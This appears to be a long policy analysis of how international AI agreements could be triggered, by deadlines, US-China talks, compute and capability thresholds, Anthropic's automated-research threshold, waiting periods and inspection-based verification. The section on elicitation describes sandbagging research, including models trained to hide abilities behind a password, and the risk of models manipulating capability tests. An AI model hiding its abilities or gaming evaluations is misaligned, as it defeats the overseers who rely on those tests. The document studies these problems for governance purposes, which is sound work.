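With less than four weeks left, governments have reached no such agreement and almost certainly will not reach one in time. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). President Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety at the same summit.

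Governments would have had about 15 months to choose the red lines, find ways to check them, and create penalties. Ozone negotiators needed two and a half years to get from their framework convention to the Montreal Protocol, and they were dealing with only a few chemicals that everyone could identify. The signatories presumably knew how short the timetable was, but a campaign needs a date that sounds urgent, and it can criticize governments that miss it.

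But the deadline lacks most of the parts of a trigger described earlier. No government accepted it, nobody has the job of judging whether an agreement is good enough, and the call doesn't say what happens in 2027 if the deadline is missed. It is already unclear what would count as meeting it. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen about human control of military AI could optimistically be called a first red line, but it covers only two countries and has no published text or enforcement.

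### The November meeting

The US-China dialogue had an easier date to keep, since the two governments only had to talk, but their record of doing so was mixed. American officials under President Biden held AI talks with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round. AI came up again at the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. In July, AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reported that a meeting would follow in September.

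That meeting took place on time, during a round of trade negotiations in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

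At the Washington summit a few days later, the governments set a date for the next meeting but worded it slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* shows that the White House promised an exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised one "in November 2026". *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it the next "round". A round sounds like a formal session of officials, while an exchange might be just a conversation.

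In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people on the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very tight in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The account expected them to discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model. They would also need to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side fails to report. Until they do, they will have a new incident channel but no agreement on when to use it.

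Bessent raised expectations further in a speech on 10 November, saying that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent more specifically described an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should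 control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account is less detailed. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention a military agreement or a session of the dialogue.

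Neither government appears to have announced a session by the end of November. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. The White House kept its date if the leaders' conversation counts as the promised exchange, but there is no public sign that the two sides held a working session on incident reports and definitions, which the promise may have required.

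This was about the simplest date-based trigger two rivals could devise, and it still left room for argument over whether they had met it. An easy fix would be to promise a session on a named day, with a named official from each side and a joint notice afterwards, so that it would be hard to dispute whether the promise had been kept.

If the AI dialogue between the United States and China slips into 2027, no obligation will lapse or begin. The two countries' tariff truce, by contrast, expires in January 2027, so each government has a reason to deal with it before then. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the truce will be more urgent than the AI dialogue.

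### Annual meetings and the Manchester Compact

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created a panel of 40 scientists to report to the dialogue each year. This looks a little like the Montreal system, in which experts report to governments at fixed intervals. But the panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, and the governments that receive them have no shared limits on AI to adjust. Military AI is outside the mandate. If governments later agreed on limits, they would already have a panel to advise on them.

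The AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have affected companies more than states. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. In Paris, the American and British governments refused to sign the final declaration. Regular summits also do not guarantee a consistent agenda. The event's name changed from a "Safety" summit in Britain to an "Action" summit in France and an "Impact" summit in India in 2026.

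Britain now wants to use another regular meeting to get an agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister planned to broker a global deal during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham said his Manchester Compact would call for human intervention in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). He thinks AI may be close to a tipping point beyond which it outpaces human oversight, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported.

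G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). That gives negotiators almost exactly a year from Burnham's announcement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes the timetable as suffocating and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump will still be president when it meets.

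Burnham will also seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law in Britain, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The summit is therefore an informal trigger for British legislation, but there is no stated default if it fails. If Manchester ends without a compact, ministers could decide to act alone or wait for the next attempt. Parliament should ask them before November 2027 which they would do.

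A host can meet a deadline like this by asking for less. Twenty leaders could probably agree that humans should stay in control of AI, since Xi already says so and Trump has accepted a version of it for major military operations. Agreeing on who inspects a laboratory would be much harder. An announcement in Manchester would meet the deadline in either case, so the compact needs at least one commitment that an outsider could later catch a government breaking, such as a time limit for reporting incidents.

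### How far a date can miss

Fixed dates have advantages when the parties are rivals. Both sides can tell that a date has arrived without revealing secrets or trusting each other's laboratories, and neither can stop it from arriving. Companies can plan for it, and so can the officials who must hire inspectors or write rules. A government can also move to the next phase without admitting that its own AI has become dangerous. These advantages are probably decisive for talks, notifications and trial inspections, where starting a little early does no great harm.

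An automatic date still holds only if the parties choose not to change it. The European Union's AI Act scheduled its main rules for high-risk systems for August 2026. Less than nine months before that, the European Commission proposed to start them once technical standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for many of them. The Commission had some reason to propose this, because companies would otherwise have had to comply before knowing the standards. But opponents of a scheduled limit can see that slow preparation gives them a good argument for postponing it.

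A more serious problem is that fixed dates don't adjust to the pace of AI progress. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 over the four years between Montreal-style assessments, and by a factor of 243 over the five years between NPT reviews. A compute limit that made sense at one meeting could therefore be useless well before the next.

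Even a yearly conference would probably miss the last three months of Gan's timeline, when half of the progress happens. If the conference's date has nothing to do with the technology, the chance that it falls in those months is one in four. For a conference every three years, the chance is one in twelve. The parties could allow emergency meetings, but they would need some basis other than the calendar for deciding when to call one.

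Asking experts when a capability will arrive may not help drafters choose the date well, because many recent forecasts have been wrong. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

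Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Models reached 94 percent by September. If negotiators had used his forecast to schedule a review for when AI could solve about a third of those problems, they would have met in December 2026, when models could already solve nearly all of them.

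Revenue and mathematics scores are poor measures of danger, and 18 months is a short record. The next forecasts could miss in the other direction, as the company leaders' forecasts slightly did. But because loosening limits too early is more dangerous than tightening them too early, drafters should set tightening dates earlier than the typical expert suggests and loosening dates later.

When dates proved unsuitable, members of the Montreal Protocol moved them. An AI treaty could do the same with a standing scientific panel and adjustments that take effect within weeks. The voting rule would be harder to copy, because the protocol can bind a country that voted against an adjustment. Its members accepted this for refrigerants, but the United States and China are unlikely to let a majority of other states decide when they must stop training their most advanced models. If both keep a veto, either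 can block a change to an outdated date.

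## Capability and compute thresholds

Some triggers depend on what AI systems can do, so they fire early when progress is fast and late when it is slow. Drafters usually write them as a promise that if a system can do X, measure Y will apply. Someone then has to find out whether the system can do X. Companies have tried to do this with their own models since 2023 and found it harder than they expected.

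### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR in 2023 on the idea of a responsible scaling policy. A company with such a policy states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the model would then need. Anthropic published the first one that September. A year later, Karnofsky described the general form of such policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to keep ordinary users from getting this help, delaying the model if necessary until the safeguard worked.

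Governments soon adopted the same approach. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China was not among them, but Chinese scientists helped write the Venice statement. Its early-warning thresholds work the same way, as does the pause in Plan A. In a deal between states, though, each government makes a promise about companies whose internal work its rival cannot observe.

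The companies' own promises have weakened. Anthropic's old policy was to stop training above a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

By then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite of its policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the change, gives another reason. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects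 companies to be in it for a long time. He thinks that if a company paused over a danger it could not demonstrate, most people would see this as crying wolf.

Treaty drafters face the same gap between doubting that a model is safe and proving that it is dangerous. They could set a threshold that applies once someone shows that a model is dangerous, or once its developer can no longer show that it is safe. Two rival governments would more easily agree on the first, but by Karnofsky's account, proof of danger may come years after the doubt. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were tolerable on doubt alone because they were a fairly small burden. A government would probably want stronger evidence before it halted its leading companies.

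### From a definition to a declared crossing

Testers first need a definition of the capability. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. The lower was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which combines growth in compute with gains from better algorithms. That version put a dramatic acceleration at roughly a thousandfold increase within a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still uses the term but illustrates it with an 81-fold increase, because it assumes a slower starting rate. A company can revise its definition whenever it likes, but two states would have to renegotiate theirs, and by then each would know which wording suited its own models.

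The next step is to choose tests that show when a model has passed a threshold, but Anthropic concedes in the same policy that it cannot yet specify them in much detail. Tests also become obsolete quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. If negotiators had written a threshold of "50 percent on Tier 4" into a treaty at the launch, they would have thought it distant, but a model would have passed it within 14 months. The test can no longer usefully rank the best models, because even a model far more capable than GPT-6 Astra could score at most 2.4 points higher.

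Drafters could avoid this by naming an institution that writes new tests rather than a specific test. Without good tests, companies fall back on weaker evidence. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed its own staff about how far its model could automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and found that it offered little evidence either way, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this view on other evidence.

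Testers must then draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model scores higher with better tools, more time to reason or a little extra training, so careless testing can underestimate what it can do. A model can also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user typed a password, and prompted others to fail questions about dangerous subjects while answering the rest normally. A government that wanted to stay under a limit could give inspectors a password-locked model. A model might also sandbag without being told to, and Anthropic expects AI systems to get better at noticing and manipulating tests.

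Inspectors can often undo a password lock by retraining the model. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that training a locked model on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability. But the developer would have to give inspectors the model's weights or run the training under their supervision, and few governments would allow a rival's inspectors either kind of access.

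Even honest tests miss things, so a sensible threshold includes a safety margin. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without new safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The margin has to cover abilities the testers missed and any the developer adds before the next test, so the size it needs depends on the speed of progress. If progress becomes twice as fast, a margin meant to last six months will last only three.

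Finally, someone declares that a model has crossed the threshold, and the timing depends on which models count. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. A treaty that required tests at release would miss an unreleased model that was already helping to build its successor. The treaty would have to require tests at the end of training or at first internal use, both of which happen where outsiders can't see them.

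### Counting computation

A compute threshold replaces most of these judgments with arithmetic. For the usual kind of language model, the training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) that the model uses for each token, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and a token is a word or a fragment of one. The network does about two operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

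The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token.

6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

DeepSeek later trained V3 further to make R1, which fits the estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for R1. That estimate falls between the two best-known thresholds.

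| Rule | Training compute | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, monitored threshold | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| MIRI agreement, strict threshold | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks |

The MIRI agreement would therefore forbid training V3 again, while the EU's extra duties would not automatically apply to it. The EU threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to warrant the extra duties, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the duty to notify can begin before the model crosses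 it.

Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and guessing too high could do enormous harm. Their strict threshold is slightly below the training compute of several 2025 models, including gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

The proposed limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities makes the ban much harder to break than the approval rule. Each chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. Sixteen chips would then take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where approval is required, but five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where the ban begins. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore carry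 out a run that needed approval without asking for it, though probably not a banned one.

Fixed compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years will achieve what takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> today, which is just under the EU's threshold.

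Computation after the main training run also weakens compute thresholds. In a 2023 paper, Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or having it write out its reasoning. Most raised scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Since then, companies have built models that do better the longer they reason about a question. The EU counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data toward its threshold, but only up to deployment. After that, a developer can run a model that falls below the threshold for as long as it likes, in as many copies as its chips allow.

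The arithmetic is also of little use to outsiders who lack the inputs. DeepSeek published N and D, but the leading American companies no longer do. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, puts its training compute at around 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP but calls the figure speculative because it is based on the company's overall supply of chips. A threefold error would matter a great deal for a limit set near the frontier, but not for the thresholds in the table, because Mythos would still exceed the highest of them, the EU's, more than thirtyfold. Rivals could therefore agree fairly easily on a compute threshold for selecting which models to test, as the EU's does, but they should not expect to use the same threshold to determine when AI has become dangerous.

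### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

The most informative test of a capability threshold so far came from a company's policy rather than a treaty. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has sped up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so meeting the threshold would take an 81-fold gain in one year.

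To meet this threshold, progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A forecast of the doubling is enough, because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" it.

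In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

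METR was meanwhile carrying out a larger study at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

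Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evidence METR could publish came mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

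Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, thought the public report was enough to show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she also worked out how much faster the researchers must be. With the numbers in Anthropic's policy, an 81-fold gain in a year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold if compute still only triples. Algorithms previously improved threefold a year, so a 27-fold improvement is three years of progress in one. But researchers also need compute for experiments, and its growth has not sped up. If labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace requires three squared, or nine, times as much effective labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner.

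In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close to her figure, although METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A treaty clause about "doubling" would need to specify whether it means researchers' productivity or the pace of progress, because productivity would double long before the pace did.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed over about two weeks in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it announced that it had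 met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

A company has good reason to act on a forecast. Benchmark scores show how fast research was moving when it produced the models, so a company that waits for them will always decide late. If progress doubles in speed, research advances twice as far during the same delay. But Anthropic has not published which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

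The determination also did not force Anthropic to slow down. Under its policy, the company plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment, and publish reports for outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them on its own. In roadmap terms, the determination triggered a next phase that consisted mostly of closer monitoring.

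### What a rival could have learned

Suppose the United States and China had already agreed to slow down together once AI doubled the rate of progress at any company. A Chinese official could have learned from METR's conclusion on 5 November and Anthropic's declaration five days later that Anthropic believed it had met the condition, that METR, an evaluator with unusual access, broadly agreed about the speed, and that neither was sure.

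Checking any of this would have been much harder. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The public record of released models could also have misled the official. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that, based on those models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. The case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

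Anthropic made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers, some of which are Chinese. The evidence most likely to convince a rival that AI is speeding up research is also likely to show the rival how to do the same. Any threshold based on automated research will have this problem. Results from a test of whether a model can help make a weapon are easier to share, because a government can report the score without revealing how the company trained the model.

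An official in Beijing might also have doubted Anthropic's motives. In June, the company published internal figures in *When AI builds itself* and called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. Some critics dismissed this as marketing or as an attempt to have regulators hold back competitors, Long Yue reported for Wallstreetcn in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. The November declaration came nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors could easily have taken it as good news.

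American officials would have had more trouble learning about the acceleration if it had happened in China. They might have had no securities filing to read and no evaluator inside the company. They would also have had no legal power over the company, whereas Congress could demand the unredacted METR report, as Mowshowitz urges. A threshold of this kind is therefore easier to observe in the more open country, which gives that country reason to object to it.

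METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests a partial solution. Anthropic could remove confidential details, but METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how much they depended on hidden evidence. Two governments could let an examiner into each other's companies on similar terms and receive only a yes or no answer, but they would have to trust the examiner. METR disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose future access if it criticized redactions. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

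### A speed limit on self-improvement

Governments could limit the rate of AI progress from the start instead of waiting to find out whether progress has doubled. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei notes that AI companies have used AI in small ways for years to improve their next models, so a law cannot simply ban self-improvement. He wants to stop the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

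Anthropic CEO Amodei would slow AI development with a waiting period. A company that finished a frontier model significantly more capable than the last one could not use the new model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

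An advantage of a waiting period over Anthropic's threshold is that each new frontier model triggers its own wait, so nobody has to decide whether self-improvement has begun or compare progress with an earlier rate. That comparison is difficult under a doubling rule. METR noted that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was, and a Chinese company catching up by copying others might double its speed with little help from AI. Under a waiting period, inspectors would need to know when training ended and what the company did with the model afterwards. Someone would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

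Waiting periods would probably delay superintelligence only modestly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a delay of about four months from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei hoped in his first essay that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not.

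The AI Futures Project reached similar results in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. It estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The two sets of estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain.

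Lifland likes waiting periods but wants longer ones. He would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that judgments about individual models are bound to be contested. A cap would avoid many of these disputes because inspectors would measure compute. But they would need a breakdown of each company's compute, similar to the one METR did not get to check.

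He disagrees with Amodei more deeply about how much time the world needs. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks good choices can make the risks very small. The AI Futures Project thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require a deal between the two countries. It favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher still. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

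Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the reasoning behind the proposal, arguing that Amodei asserts without showing that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field and draw other companies toward better safety practices. Mowshowitz answers that this also draws them into a faster race, and that the leading companies' practices are still badly inadequate. His earlier piece, Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that Anthropic's business plan depended on "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that the company told investors it would lose to rivals otherwise. A company in that position can accept 14 days, but it would have a strong commercial reason to resist an agency that wanted to turn 90 days into a year.

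A speed limit that applied only in the US would also use up part of the American lead. If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, as Finke estimates, a delay of three and a half to five months would use up at least half of that lead, unless Chinese companies also slowed down for lack of American ideas to follow. The US government would therefore have good reason to ask China to adopt the same rule. To check compliance, each side would have to find out whether the other's researchers were using a model that outsiders might not know existed.

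## Readiness of verification

A government that cannot tell whether its rival has a secret model will hesitate to limit its own companies. Some roadmaps therefore begin limits only once each side can check that the other is keeping them. This appeals to states that distrust each other, because neither has to accept limits in exchange for a mere promise. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the incentive to cheat on a pause would be enormous, because a developer that kept going while others stopped could take the lead.

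The history of arms control shows the risk of agreements without inspections. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret biological weapons program.

No inspection system catches every violation, so the parties have to decide how much checking is enough. Two governments could sign a promise of "limits once verification is ready" with quite different systems in mind.

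### What "ready" could mean

Nuclear inspectors work to a numerical standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if it is in a form that someone could quickly put into a weapon. A usable definition for AI would likewise specify which violation inspectors must detect, with what probability, how quickly, and which secrets they may learn in the process. An invented example:

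> *Verification is ready when inspectors have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at a declared data center, ten or more days before it finishes, without learning the model's weights, training data or algorithms.*

The ten days give governments time to stop the run. The last condition protects the country under inspection, but inspectors also have information to protect. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to pass.

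The parties should also agree on a tolerable rate of false alarms. If inspectors visited honest operators 2,400 times a year and wrongly reported a violation after 1 percent of visits, they would make 24 false accusations a year.

### Catching a hidden run

Suppose a country secretly trains a model at a declared data center while telling inspectors that it uses the chips only to answer customers' questions. The training run takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which about 4,800 H100 chips would finish in 60 days at the chip speeds used earlier. Suppose also that an inspector who visits during the run has an 80 percent chance of recognizing it.

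If inspectors come every 90 days on a fixed schedule, the operator can start the day after a visit and finish a month before the next one, so the chance of detection is zero. Inspectors therefore need to arrive unannounced. They could decide at random each morning whether to visit, with a probability of 1/T, so that visits are T days apart on average. The chance of catching a run of L days before it finishes is then

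P = 1 − (1 − 0.8/T)<sup>L</sup>

On any one day, the chance that inspectors come and recognize the run is 0.8/T. The run goes undetected only if this happens on none of the L days.

| Length of run | Visits every 90 days on average | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 41% | 80% | Over 99% |
| 20 days | 16% | 42% | 91% |
| 7 days | 6% | 17% | 57% |

Monthly visits have a 74 percent chance of detecting the 60-day run in time, which is below the 80 percent standard. They would meet the standard if all 60 days counted, but the definition requires detection with ten days to spare, so only the first 50 count. Visits every 25 days would raise the chance to 80 percent. The two governments could settle this argument about readiness by hiring more inspectors.

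The operator could also shorten the run to 20 days by using three times as many chips. Better algorithms would have a similar effect without extra chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the 60-day run takes 20 days after one year and about a week after two, and the chance that monthly visits catch it drops from 80 percent to 42 percent and then 17 percent. Verification would still formally count as ready, because the shorter runs would no longer exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the parties lowered the threshold to cover these runs, their inspectors could no longer enforce it. A certificate of readiness should therefore expire, probably within a year.

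Inspectors would struggle to enforce a low compute threshold if they relied on visits from the start. The same 4,800 chips would reach the MIRI agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six days, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips.

All these figures assume that inspectors know about the site. If there is only a 50 percent chance that they do, every figure in the table halves, and no number of visits can raise the chance of detection above 50 percent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects intelligence agencies to do much of the work of finding undeclared data centers.

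Whether an 80 percent chance of catching a cheater is enough depends on what the cheater could gain. IFP compares spot checks on computing work to tax audits, which deter people even though auditors do not read every receipt. But a tax authority can fine cheaters more than they gained. A state that expected a decisive and permanent lead might accept an 80 percent chance of being caught.

### Methods as milestones

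A verification method can serve as a milestone if both states can confirm that it is working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report, identifies more than 20 mechanisms and combines them into six layers. It also lists open research problems, so a roadmap would probably have to start with only some of the layers.

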